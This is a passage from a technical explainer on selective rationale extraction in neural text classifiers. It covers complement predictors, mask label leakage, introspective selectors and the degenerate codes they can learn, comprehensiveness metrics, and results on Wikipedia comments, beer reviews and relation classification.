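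Image research has also tested whether to reward errors. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained one network to mask the relevant parts of an image and a classifier to recognize what was left. When they rewarded the masking network for the classifier's errors, they noticed that some masks pushed the prediction towards a similar class, such as another breed of dog, without covering all the evidence. They therefore rewarded uncertainty instead, measured by the entropy of the classifier's output.

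Rewarding uncertainty helped much more when the classifier was fixed. It cut the localization error from 75.9% to 53.5% with a fixed classifier, but only from 37.0% to 36.5% with one that kept learning. Continued learning apparently removes most of the benefit of misleading the classifier, so the choice of the fourth term may matter less in a well-trained game than the "not an idiot" example suggests.

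Żołna and colleagues also found that gaps can mislead a classifier. When masks trained against a fixed classifier removed regions from images, most classifiers failed on those images, but their accuracy rose dramatically when a simple program filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. The images therefore still contained enough evidence for classification, but the gaps had obscured it.

### How the gaps reveal the label

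Suppose 50 of 100 comments are attacks, each with exactly one attacking word. An honest selector keeps that word in each attack and nothing from the harmless comments. Each attack's complement then has one gap and each harmless comment's complement has none, so the complement predictor can score 100% by checking for a gap, without using the remaining words, which wouldn't help it predict the label anyway.

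The selection is as good as it could be, yet H(Y|R^c) is 0 and the comprehensiveness condition fails for every positive margin. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give an identity that separates the two sources of information. In the notation used here, with I for mutual information, it reads:

I(Y; R^c) = I(Y; R^c | Z) + I(Y; Z) − I(Y; Z | R^c)

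The first term on the right is the information the remaining words give about the label once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the complement, which is zero if the blanks are visible, because the complement then determines the mask. In the example, the words contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit.

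Rong and colleagues showed that masks can be nearly as informative in practice. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and took masks from standard methods for ranking pixels by their importance to a classifier. A new classifier that received only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that received the full images. These masks did not come from a selector in a training game, and pixel masks can trace an object's shape, which word masks cannot. But a developer could run the same test on text by training a classifier on a selector's masks alone and comparing its accuracy with the complement predictor's.

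The leak can also make the rationales worse. Without a remedy, the complement predictor outputs 1 for each attack and the fourth term is (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, even though the selector has removed all the evidence. The selector can reduce this penalty by removing a decoy word from every harmless comment too, so that the gaps no longer distinguish the classes. Each decoy adds only 0.0075 to the loss with the settings above. The rationales for harmless comments would then contain irrelevant words.

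### Swapping the masks

Carton and colleagues train the complement predictor on a mixture of correct and incorrect masks to break the link between gaps and labels. They sort each batch of N comments by label and pick about half at random. A chosen comment at position i gets the mask of the comment at position N − i. Clear attacks therefore tend to get the masks of harmless comments, and vice versa, while every comment keeps its own label.

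With the 100 comments, this gives four groups of about 25:

| Comment | Mask | Gap? | Attacking word visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Its own | Yes | No |
| Attack | From a harmless comment | No | Yes |
| Harmless | Its own | No | There is none |
| Harmless | From an attack | Yes | There is none |

An attack has a gap with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A harmless comment has one with probability ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. So the presence of a gap by itself no longer helps predict the label.

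In the second group, the complement predictor trains on attacks whose attacking word is left visible. Carton and colleagues accept that this might slow its learning, since the real complements will look different. But it probably also helps, because continued training on visible insults makes the complement predictor less likely to forget them once the selector has learned to remove them.

The drawback is that the complement predictor's loss no longer measures H(Y|R^c). In the example, an ideal complement predictor is certain about the 50 comments without a gap, because the attacking word is still visible in any attack among them. It can only guess about the other 50, so its average cross-entropy is 0.5 bits. The uncertainty given the real complements is 0 bits if the gaps are visible and would be 1 bit if they were not. The loss matches neither figure, so it can't be used to check the comprehensiveness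 condition.

Swapping also leaves part of the leak in place. When no attacking word is visible, a gap still matters because it could be hiding one. Among such comments, half of those with a gap are attacks, and none of those without a gap are. The selector's penalty uses the real masks, so the complement predictor outputs 0.5 for every attack and 0 for every harmless comment, which still separates the classes perfectly. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* uses this kind of conditional dependence to identify "encoding" explanations, which predict better than the values they show should allow.

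Still, the repair does most of what the selector needs. The penalty for an attack whose attacking word has been removed falls from 0.90 to 0.20, while leaving the word in still costs 0.90. The incentive to use decoys also shrinks. The next table adds up the fourth term over all 100 comments, together with the cost of any decoys, for an ideal complement predictor:

| Training of the complement predictor | Honest selector | Selector that adds decoys |
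|---|---|---|
| Real masks only | 45.3 | 20.6 |
| Half the masks swapped | 10.3 | 8.4 |

Decoys still pay, but far less than before. (The last figure assumes that a decoy's mask never happens to cover the attacking word when it is swapped into an attack.)

The equal probabilities also depend on equal numbers of attacks and harmless comments. If 10 comments in a batch of 100 are attacks, only the 10 harmless comments at the other end of the ordering can receive a mask with a gap. Half of the attacks then have a gap, compared with about 5 of the 90 harmless comments, so gaps and labels remain correlated. This case is closer to the real data, because the accuracy and F1 that Carton and colleagues report for their classifiers imply that roughly a tenth of the test comments were attacks.

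An alternative is to train the complement predictor on random masks. EVAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues for evaluating explanations, does this by hiding each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. The mask is then independent of the label, so an ideal network learns the probability of the label given only the values it receives. Suppose the comments in the balanced example have 20 words each and the attacking word is equally likely to be any of them. Given an attack with only that word hidden, an ideal network would output 1/21, or about 0.05, instead of 0.5. A real network might do worse, because random masks hide about half of each text and it would almost never have trained on a comment with a single gap.

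It is unclear how much the gaps mattered in the experiments. Carton and colleagues apply the mask inside the recurrent network, which carries forward its previous output at each dropped word. This may make a gap harder to detect than a visible blank in the text. They also report no results for the complement predictor without swapping, so the benefit of swapping is supported by the argument but was not measured.

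### The case for visible gaps

Visible gaps help prevent degeneration. The rationale and the complement share one mask, so the complement predictor can also read any code that the predictor can read from the positions of the selected words. Under the first-word/last-word code, the complement begins with a blank if the review is negative and ends with one if it is positive. H(Y|R^c) is then 0 whatever the other words are, so the code fails the comprehensiveness condition.

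To detect this code from the evidence left in the complement, the complement predictor would first have to learn which words express an opinion, whereas the position of a blank is easy to learn. Visible gaps could therefore expose the code early in training, before the selector and predictor come to depend on it. Swapping the masks would remove this early signal, since half of the reviews would have their blank at the wrong end. (Some codes use the identity of the kept words and leave no trace in the gaps.)

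Which consideration matters more depends on the task. In attack detection, only one class contains evidence, so even an honest selector leaves gaps that reveal the label. In beer reviews, both classes contain evidence, so an honest selector removes words from both. Codes are probably also a smaller danger for Carton and colleagues, who train on numerical labels.

Yu and colleagues keep the blanks in place and don't describe any swapping, so their complement predictor can use the gaps. One consequence is that its loss can only go so high. If honest masks for positive and negative reviews differ enough that the gaps alone identify the label 80% of the time, an ideal complement predictor's loss cannot exceed about 0.72 bits. An honest selector then cannot achieve a margin above that, even with a perfect predictor.

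The selector may respond by making its masks look alike for both labels. This discourages position codes, but it can lead to padding. If the evidence is usually two words long in positive reviews and four in negative ones, the selector could add two arbitrary words to the positive rationales. Yu and colleagues' length penalty doesn't discourage this if the rationale stays within the limit s.

The accuracy of their complement predictor is also harder to interpret, because it combines evidence in the words with evidence in the gaps. When Yu and colleagues hid every word of the short beer reviews, the complement predictor scored 51.3%, close to chance, so the length of a review reveals almost nothing about its label. But a mask that hides every word has no pattern, so this result doesn't show how informative a selector's masks are. The same problem affects newer methods that still multiply the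 text by the mask, such as *Breaking Free from MMI*, if they train a classifier on the unselected text.

### Results on Wikipedia comments

Carton and colleagues trained their models on an existing set of roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks. To test the rationales, they asked 40 undergraduates to highlight the attacks in 1,089 comments, with about four students per comment, and took the majority vote for each word. They used 549 of these comments for tuning and 540 for testing. The students agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for individual words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

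The comparison has three versions of the model. All three predicted attacks with 95% accuracy, so the differences lie in the rationales:

| | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Phrase precision | Phrase recall | Phrase F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Two players, default of 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Complement predictor, default of 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
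| Average human annotator | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The phrase-level measures treat a highlighted passage as found if the selector kept any word of it. LIME, applied to an already trained classifier, reached a word-level F1 of only 0.33.

Setting the default raised word precision by ten points and slightly lowered recall, as one would expect if the selector no longer had to keep words from harmless comments. Adding the complement predictor raised word recall by nine points without reducing precision. The final model comes close to the average annotator in word F1 but has much lower precision.

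However, Carton and colleagues added the complement predictor to find attacks that a minimal rationale would miss, and phrase recall, the closest measure of this, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. Most of the extra words therefore seem to come from passages that the selector had already partly found. Highlighting more of each insult is still useful to a moderator.

There was little room for improvement on phrase recall because the two-player model kept more than it needed. Carton and colleagues removed the separate pieces of its rationales one at a time and found that 65% of the removals improved its objective. On average, though, removing a piece made the objective worse, because removing the pieces that mattered made it much worse. They suggest that the selector keeps extra phrases when it can't tell which ones the predictor needs. With the complement predictor, 47% of removals improved the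 objective. Room for improvement was also limited because only 13% of the annotated comments contained several attacks.

The size of the complement predictor's effect is uncertain. The version with it also used a higher length weight, 0.0015 per word instead of 0.0006. The higher weight should shorten rationales, which makes the gain in recall more impressive. But Carton and colleagues tested statistical significance only against the original two-player model, not between the last two versions, and they did not try the complement predictor with the default left at 0.5. They also tuned the settings to match human highlighting, which most developers would not have.

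## What changes when the selector is told the predicted label?

In the games described so far, the selector receives only the text and has to learn which label the words support while it learns which words to keep. Yu and colleagues also tried giving it a predicted label, a design that *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls introspective. The label made the final predictions more accurate, but it also makes a code easier for the selector and predictor to learn. Critics can also raise a new objection, that the rationale may only justify a decision another part of the system has already made.

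### How the introspective selector works

The system processes a text in five steps:

1. An ordinary classifier, trained beforehand, reads the full text and gives each label a probability.
2. The program keeps only the most likely label, written ỹ(X).
3. It turns that label into an embedding (a list of learned numbers), which becomes the starting state of the LSTM that selects words. The network updates this state from word to word, so the label can affect every decision to keep or drop a word.
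4. The selector outputs a mask, Z = z̃(X, ỹ(X)), which splits the text into rationale and complement as before.
5. The predictor labels the text from the rationale alone. It doesn't receive ỹ, and its label is the system's final output.

The selector doesn't receive the classifier's confidence, so a label predicted with probability 0.51 produces the same embedding as one predicted with probability 0.99.

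Using the true label in step 2 would not work because new texts don't come with one. It would also let the selector pass on information that the text doesn't contain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that an explanation built from the true label can predict that label better than the full input does. In their hypothetical example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation leaves out the word "denies" from a note that the patient "denies chest pain". They also prove that an explanation built from a predicted label cannot predict the true label better than the full input does on average, because the predicted label is computed from that input.

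Yu and colleagues' theorem about their three conditions still applies for the same reason. Its proof requires that H(Y|R) is never lower than H(Y|X), which is true of any rationale computed from the text alone. The introspective selector's rationale qualifies because ỹ is itself a function of the text. If the full text leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the label, as in the earlier example of inconsistent reviewers, a selector given ỹ cannot get H(Y|R) below 0.53, whereas one given the true label could encode it in the rationale and reach 0.

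The theorem covers every way of assigning masks to texts, so it can't show whether introspection helps or hurts. An ordinary selector with enough capacity could compute the predicted label ỹ internally and produce the same masks, so providing the label only changes which masks training is likely to find.

### Why the label improves accuracy

Yu and colleagues argue that texts contain "a sea" of short clues, and that a selector may fail to identify which ones go with the correct label and select misleading ones instead. For example, given the invented review "murky and dull, but with a huge tan head and thick lacing", a selector limited to a few words must keep either the criticism or the praise. If it selects the wrong one, the predictor cannot correct the mistake.

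An ordinary selector learns to make this choice from noisy policy-gradient updates, whereas the classifier gets a much cleaner signal by training on the full text with standard gradient descent. This probably explains why the selector benefits from being given a label that it could in principle have inferred.

With two players and 10% of the words kept, introspection raised accuracy on beer reviews from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a full-text classifier. The precision of the rationales fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. A selector that simply encodes ỹ also lets the predictor match the classifier, so the higher accuracy alone isn't evidence of better clues. The fall in precision suggests that some of the gain came from encoding.

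### Why the label makes a code easier

Without the label, a selector has to learn both how to classify the text and how to signal the result before it can use a code. The introspective selector is given the predicted label, so it only has to learn how to signal it. For the first-word/last-word code, this means linking one starting state to the first word and the other to the last. Yu and colleagues give the example of a selector that highlights a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones.

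Liu and colleagues attribute degeneration to selection changing how a pattern in the original texts relates to the label. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains a full stop, so a full stop gives no information about the label. If the selector keeps a full stop only when ỹ is positive, and ỹ is right 88% of the time, a review whose rationale is a full stop has a 0.88 probability of being positive. The predictor is then correct to treat the full stop as a sign of a positive review, although the connection exists only because of the selector.

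Yu and colleagues show what may be a partial case. A negative review says that the beer "looks pretty gross" and has "no head, no lacing". Without a complement predictor, the introspective selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no" but omitted "pretty gross". The two copies of "no" are weak evidence of a complaint, so this case is less clear-cut than a pure code. With a complement predictor, the selector kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

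For this reason, Yu and colleagues call the three-player game "critical for the introspective model". The game penalizes the selector for leaving phrases like "pretty gross" in the complement.

However, the complement predictor doesn't stop the selector from including a code for the label alongside real evidence. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a selector that keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. They argue that introspective training cannot prevent this, since the selector can add the cue to a comprehensive rationale and the predictor can ignore everything else. The longer rationale also makes the cue harder to notice.

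Their cue might not work in Yu and colleagues' game, because the complement predictor can learn to check whether the second word is missing. A cue that depends on which word is kept is harder to detect. In the lacing example, the selector could keep the lacing phrase and a full stop for positive reviews, or the phrase and a comma for negative ones. If the reviews have enough punctuation that the complement doesn't reveal which mark is missing, L_p is 0, L_c is 1 bit and the hinge is zero, the same as for the phrase alone.

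In that example, adding the punctuation doesn't help the selector, since the phrase already determines the label. It helps more in ambiguous reviews, where readers most need an explanation, because the classifier's prediction from the full text is more reliable there than anything the predictor can infer from a few words.

### When the classifier is wrong

Suppose the true label of the "murky and dull" review is positive, but the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.52. The selector receives "negative". There are at least three possible results:

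| What the selector keeps | Predictor's label | What a reader is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "murky", "dull" | Negative (wrong) | The reviewer plainly disliked the beer's appearance |
| "huge tan head", "thick lacing" | Positive (right) | The reviewer plainly liked it |
| A comma that encodes "negative" | Negative (wrong) | The explanation makes no sense |

The first result is the most misleading. The rationale is accurate in that the predictor did receive "murky" and "dull", but it doesn't show the reader the praise or how close the classifier came to the opposite label. With the comma, the reader can at least see that there is a problem.

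The second result is possible because the selector's reward depends on the true label, not on whether the rationale supports ỹ. With the per-text rewards from the earlier example (λ_gap = 1 and h = 0.5), keeping "murky" and "dull" earns −1.5 if the predictor is wrong and the complement predictor gets the label right from the praise. Keeping the praise earns 1 if the criticism misleads the complement predictor. Training therefore encourages the selector to override the classifier when it can recognize a mistake. The selector may see few mistakes during training, though, if the classifier was trained on the same texts and makes fewer errors on them than on new ones.

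For some inputs, an explanation built from the predicted class can also make that class look more likely than it is, as *Don't be fooled* proves. In one example, a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted passages misses the evidence for survival. The paper is mainly about methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score features for a chosen class, but a selector that receives only the top label has the same problem.

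Suppose the selector keeps only "murky" and "dull" from two equally common kinds of review. Given the full text, a negative label is 52% likely for one kind and 98% likely for the other. The predictor cannot distinguish them from these two words, so its best estimate for both is 75%. That is right on average but much too high for the first kind. A reader who sees only the two words might be even more confident that the label is negative.

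The selector's incentive to mislead the complement predictor may make this worse. In a negative review that contains some praise, the selector can mislead that predictor by leaving the praise unselected, and access to the predicted label ỹ makes it easier to separate the evidence for a label from the evidence against it.

### Does the rationale explain the decision?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a system designed to select and then predict can turn into one that predicts, selects and predicts again. They invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector predicts a negative label because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, then passes on only "disappointed". The predictor also predicts a negative label, and to the reader the system seems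 to have innocently misread that word. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the predicted label.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a first prediction hidden inside the selector. The introspective design makes that prediction an explicit step. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar system to show what could go wrong. In their example, a full-text classifier chooses a label, a selector keeps the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the label, and a predictor learns to reproduce the label from those words. The rationales would look reasonable, but Zheng and colleagues argue that one can't understand the decision without understanding the first classifier, which is a black box.

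The usual reply is that the final label depends only on the selected words. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is why people treat the rationale as the explanation, and Liu and colleagues call this "certification of exclusion". It also holds for the introspective selector, since the predictor receives neither ỹ nor the unselected words.

The reply is correct, but it covers only one kind of change to the text. If the mask stays fixed and "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", the final label cannot change, because the predictor never receives that word. If the whole system runs again on the edited review, the classifier may output "positive", the selector may keep "interesting", and the final label may change too. Someone who wants to know why the system called the review negative usually cares about the second case. Any selector that reads the full text has this problem, but introspection lets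 the unselected words affect the final label more directly. However, it also lets a developer record ỹ and check when the final label differs from it.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between a rationale that summarizes a text before any decision and one that gives evidence for a decision already made. An introspective rationale is closer to the second kind, because the selection depends on the predicted label ỹ. However, nothing checks that the selected words support ỹ, and the predictor may output a different label.

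Predict-select-verify uses a different order. One model first classifies the full text, and that label is final. The selector then has to find words from which the same model gives the same label. This guarantees that the words support the decision under that model, and the selection cannot reduce accuracy. However, unselected words can now affect the label directly, so the method no longer certifies that they had no influence on it.

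*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* makes the objection more precise. A selection encodes the label if knowing that the selector chose these words helps predict the label beyond what the words themselves reveal:

p(Y | the words, and the selector chose them) ≠ p(Y | the words)

One of its examples, the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," fits the introspective selector well. A selector could use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then keep "terrible" because that word is generally a stronger sign of a negative review. "Terrible" describes the reviewer's day, but a reader would take it as a comment on the movie.

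There is some evidence that the masks from ordinary two-player selectors carry signals about the predicted label. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from its masks alone, without the words. On Lei and colleagues' method, the classifier was right 59.7% of the time for sentences from film reviews and 69.1% for full reviews, where guessing would give 50%. They caution that this doesn't prove the predictor uses the masks. A selector that isn't signalling the label can also produce different masks for different labels. They did not test an introspective selector.

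A developer could test one directly by giving the selector the opposite label and running the predictor again. If the final label switches even for reviews whose evidence all points one way, the predictor is mostly repeating the label that the selector received. (Class-wise adversarial rationalization, a later game, gives selectors class labels deliberately, to find evidence for each class.)

Another check is to replace the predictor with one trained on random masks, which cannot have learned the selector's code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, this cut the accuracy of L2X's one-pixel explanations to 11.4%, about chance. The same check would expose an introspective selector that used punctuation as a code, but not one that chose "terrible" in the film review, because that word predicts a negative label regardless of how it was selected.

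## How comprehensive were the rationales when tested?

Replacing the predictor can expose a code between it and the selector, but it doesn't show how much evidence the rationale leaves out. Researchers measure that by training a classifier on the complements, deleting the rationale and rerunning an existing classifier, or comparing the rationale with words that people marked. The results can differ because the unselected text may contain evidence that a particular classifier doesn't use or that a person wouldn't mark.

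### Complement accuracy, the comprehensiveness score and recall

Complement accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly from the unselected words, after training on such words. If the selector has removed all the evidence, complement accuracy falls to chance. It understates the remaining evidence if the classifier is undertrained, and overstates the evidence in the words if the gaps left by the selected words reveal the label. It also does not measure the classifier's confidence. For example, if a complement predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every review and a better selector lowers this to 0.6, the average loss rises from about 0.01 bits to 0.74 bits, but complement accuracy stays at 100%.

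DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, defined the comprehensiveness score:

comprehensiveness score = m(X) − m(X without R)

Here m is the probability that a trained model gives to the class it predicts from the full text. If the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 for a full review and 0.60 after the program deletes the rationale, the score is 0.35. A higher score is better, and a negative score means that deleting the rationale raised the probability. DeYoung and colleagues based the idea on the comprehensiveness condition, but their program uses an existing model instead of training a new one.

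The score therefore depends on what that model has learned. Suppose it recognizes opinions about lacing but not about heads. Deleting "thick lacing" lowers its probability to 0.5, so the rationale gets a high score, which suggests that it is comprehensive. But the complement still contains "huge tan head", which a new classifier could learn to use. Complement accuracy would then be high too, suggesting that the rationale isn't comprehensive.

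Another problem is that the model was trained on whole texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) points out that inputs with features removed are generally unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may therefore drop because the text is strange, not because evidence is missing. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that exploits this by recognizing texts with deleted words and changing the model's confidence only on those. On film reviews, the program raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews.

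DeYoung and colleagues don't report the score for models that select words and then classify from those words alone. They regard such models as faithful by construction and report only how well the rationales agree with human ones. The score would also be hard to interpret, since the predictor has trained only on rationales and a complement is a very different kind of input.

Recall against human markings can be computed without a second model, but it is a reliable measure of comprehensiveness only if the markings are complete. An annotator justifying a positive label might mark only "thick lacing", and a selector that keeps just that phrase would then get 100% recall. DeYoung and colleagues note that most human rationales are sufficient for a judgement but not necessarily comprehensive, and that recall measures comprehensiveness only "noisily" unless annotators have marked everything. They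 therefore collected exhaustive markings for some of their test sets. Even exhaustive markings can omit words that help a classifier. For example, if people who like a beer's smell usually like its looks too, praise for the smell helps predict the appearance rating, but no annotator would mark it as evidence about appearance.

Even two scores from the same fixed model can rank rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. A model receives four features, which one can think of as four words, and its probability for the predicted class is 1 when all four are present. Two of the possible rationales give these results:

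| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability after deleting it | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Words 2 and 3 are better if the rationale should support the prediction by itself, and words 3 and 4 are better if the prediction should collapse without it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither ranking is a measurement error. Highlighted words can mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and a developer has to decide which claim matters for the people who will use the explanation.

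Carton and colleagues' moderator needs to find every insult in a comment, and so needs to know whether the unselected text still contains evidence. Complement accuracy measures this more directly than the comprehensiveness score does, but it doesn't describe the original model. Shanklin and colleagues analyze only tests of a fixed model, not those that retrain one. A classifier trained on complements is also a new model, and it can use evidence that the original never used.

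### Why the complements need a new classifier

To test comprehensiveness, a developer can freeze the selector and then train a new classifier to predict labels from the final complements. The three-player game already contains a network that predicts labels from complements, but it trained while the selector kept changing, so it may have learned to handle earlier complements better than the final ones.

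The difference can be large, judging by a related problem. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to turn tweets into vectors that were useful for predicting sentiment, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same vectors. The encoder was rewarded when the adversary failed. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% (guessing would give 50%), so the encoder seemed to have removed the information. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same data to predict race from its vectors. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

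The same pattern appeared in all four combinations of task and attribute tested. The adversaries ended near 50%, and the new networks scored between 56.0% and 63.1%. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. The check is therefore still needed when the adversary is stronger.

The analogy with rationales is imperfect. An encoder can adjust its vectors in countless small ways to escape an adversary, whereas a selector can only keep or remove words, so the gap between old and new networks may be smaller. But the check is cheap:

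1. Freeze the selector and compute its masks for the training, development and test texts.
2. Train a new classifier on the training complements, starting from random weights, and stop when its accuracy on the development complements peaks.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test complements.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after removing the same number of words at random, and again with the masks alone.

The random deletions show how far accuracy would fall after any deletion of that size. Testing a classifier on the masks alone shows how much of the label it could infer from the gaps.

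Yu and colleagues describe such a classifier only for the two-player models, so their figures may exaggerate the benefit of the complement predictor.

### Tests on beer reviews and relation classification

Yu and colleagues compared four models on each task: the two-player method with an ordinary selector, the same method with an introspective selector, and both again with a complement predictor. They used bidirectional LSTMs with a hidden dimension of 400 and, apart from AskUbuntu, three datasets:

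- Full beer reviews, which cover several aspects. The models predicted whether the appearance rating was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold that balanced the two labels. There were 80,000 reviews for training and 994 annotated ones for testing, and the selectors kept 10% or 20% of the words.
- Appearance passages, which a program cut out of reviews by looking for headings such as "appearance:". There were 12,000 for training and 1,695 for testing, with no human markings. The rationales averaged eight words in four pieces.
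- Sentences from SemEval 2010 Task 8, in which the models classified the relation between two given entities, such as cause and effect. There were 19 labels, 7,000 training sentences and 2,717 test sentences. The rationales averaged six words in three pieces.

Annotators marked about 18% of the words in the full reviews. A selector that keeps 10% of the words can include at most 10/18, or 56%, of the marked ones, so Yu and colleagues report precision at that length. A selector that keeps 20% could include all of them, so they report recall at that length.

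The table gives all their automatic measures of rationale quality, in percent. For precision and recall, higher is better. For the complement measures, lower is better. The last column shows the result when the rationale contains the whole text and the complement is empty. (MAP is a score for ranked search results, explained below.)

| Task and measure | Random words | Two players | With complement predictor | Introspective, two players | Introspective, with complement predictor | Empty complement |
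|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, precision at 10% | 17.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 68.4 | 85.7 | n/a |
| Full reviews, recall at 20% | 19.8 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 79.4 | n/a |
| Appearance passages, complement accuracy | 83.1 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 51.3 |
| Relations, complement accuracy | 64.9 | 36.8 | 30.9 | 56.6 | 29.1 | 4.9 |
| AskUbuntu, complement MAP | n/a | 47.8 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 39.0 |

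On the full reviews, the complement predictor raised the introspective selector's recall by about 20 points and its precision by 17, while lowering predictive accuracy by less than one point. For the ordinary selector, it raised recall by five points and barely changed precision. This fits the earlier argument that a predicted label makes a code easier to learn, so the complement predictor had more to correct in the introspective selector.

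The complement predictor mostly repaired the introspective model, which then had a recall of 79.4%, about the same as the original two-player method's 80.0%. The repaired model predicted more accurately than that method at the same rationale length, with an accuracy of 86.9% compared with 83.9%. The ordinary selector with a complement predictor produced the most comprehensive rationales on this task, with a recall of 85.2%, but its accuracy was only 84.3%.

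Recall is also an easy measure to do well on with these reviews, because the annotators marked whole sentences by topic, as in Lei and colleagues' test. Yu and colleagues call the task relatively easy for this reason. They also trained their version of the two-player method to predict numerical ratings, and its precision at 10% was 90.1%, compared with 86.1% when it was trained to predict two labels. This supports their view that ratings give the selector better feedback, although the difference is modest.

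The appearance passages are a harder test, because every sentence is on topic and the selector has to find the opinion itself. Without a complement predictor, the introspective selector left complements from which a new classifier could predict the label 85.8% of the time. The figure for random deletions was 83.1%. So removing the words this selector chose did less harm than removing eight words at random, even though the predictor reached 87.0% accuracy from the chosen words. That is strong evidence of a code. (Part of the 85.8% could come from the gaps, since a code in the positions of the selected words would be visible in the complement as well.)

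Adding the complement predictor lowered this figure by 12 points, to 73.6%. With the ordinary selector, complement accuracy fell only 1.4 points, from 74.6% to 73.2%, or about 24 of the 1,695 test passages. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs and no measure of variance, so a different random starting point might erase or reverse a difference this small. A new classifier for the three-player complements might do the same, since Elazar and Goldberg's new network beat the old one by seven points.

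In every case a lot of evidence stayed outside the rationale. A classifier with the full passages scored 87.1%, and one with empty complements scored 51.3%, a difference of about 36 points. With the ordinary selector and a complement predictor, complement accuracy was still 22 points above the lower figure. (The comparison is rough because accuracy isn't proportional to information, and because an appendix gives 87.1% as the result on the development set.)

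The length limit probably explains much of this. Yu and colleagues also trained a predictor on randomly selected words from the passages, and it reached 74.3%. If a few random words predict the label that well, the evidence must be spread over much of the passage, and no selection of eight words could remove all of it. Later tests could have checked this by allowing longer rationales and measuring how fast complement accuracy fell. Yu and colleagues report only one length for this task, so we can't tell whether the selector was poor or the limit was too tight.

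The effects were largest in relation classification, where complement accuracy fell with the complement predictor from 56.6% to 29.1% for the introspective selector and from 36.8% to 30.9% for the ordinary one. The 27.5-point drop is too large to attribute to chance or to a lagging network without direct evidence for either. The 5.9-point drop is about the size of the gap between old and new networks in Elazar and Goldberg's first experiment.

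A complement accuracy of 29% is still high for a task with 19 labels, but the 4.9% baseline for empty complements may be too low. The most common label must cover at least 1/19, or 5.3%, of the test sentences, so always guessing that label would beat 4.9%. A classifier that had properly learned how common each relation is would probably beat 4.9% too.

Yu and colleagues' examples show a benefit and a drawback. One sentence says that four strains of avian influenza viruses "have caused human infections", and the task is to recognize a cause and its effect. The original two-player method kept "viruses, only four have caused" and omitted the effect. The introspective model with a complement predictor kept "infections" as well. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the same model kept "working for a software company" and "loans". Yu and colleagues think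 that the two entities, "software" and "company", would have been enough. They suggest that words such as "working" happen to correlate with certain labels in this dataset.

Complement control encourages a selector to include any words that correlate with the label in the training data. The complement predictor can use these words if they are left out of the rationale, so the selector reduces its penalty by including them. A comprehensive rationale in this sense contains everything that predicts the label, which may be more than a person would count as a reason for it.

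Across these three tasks, the complement predictor helped a great deal where the selector had degenerated badly and only a little elsewhere. Carton and colleagues found a small improvement in the share of personal attacks their model detected, which fits this pattern because their two-player model already detected most of them.

### Weaker results on AskUbuntu

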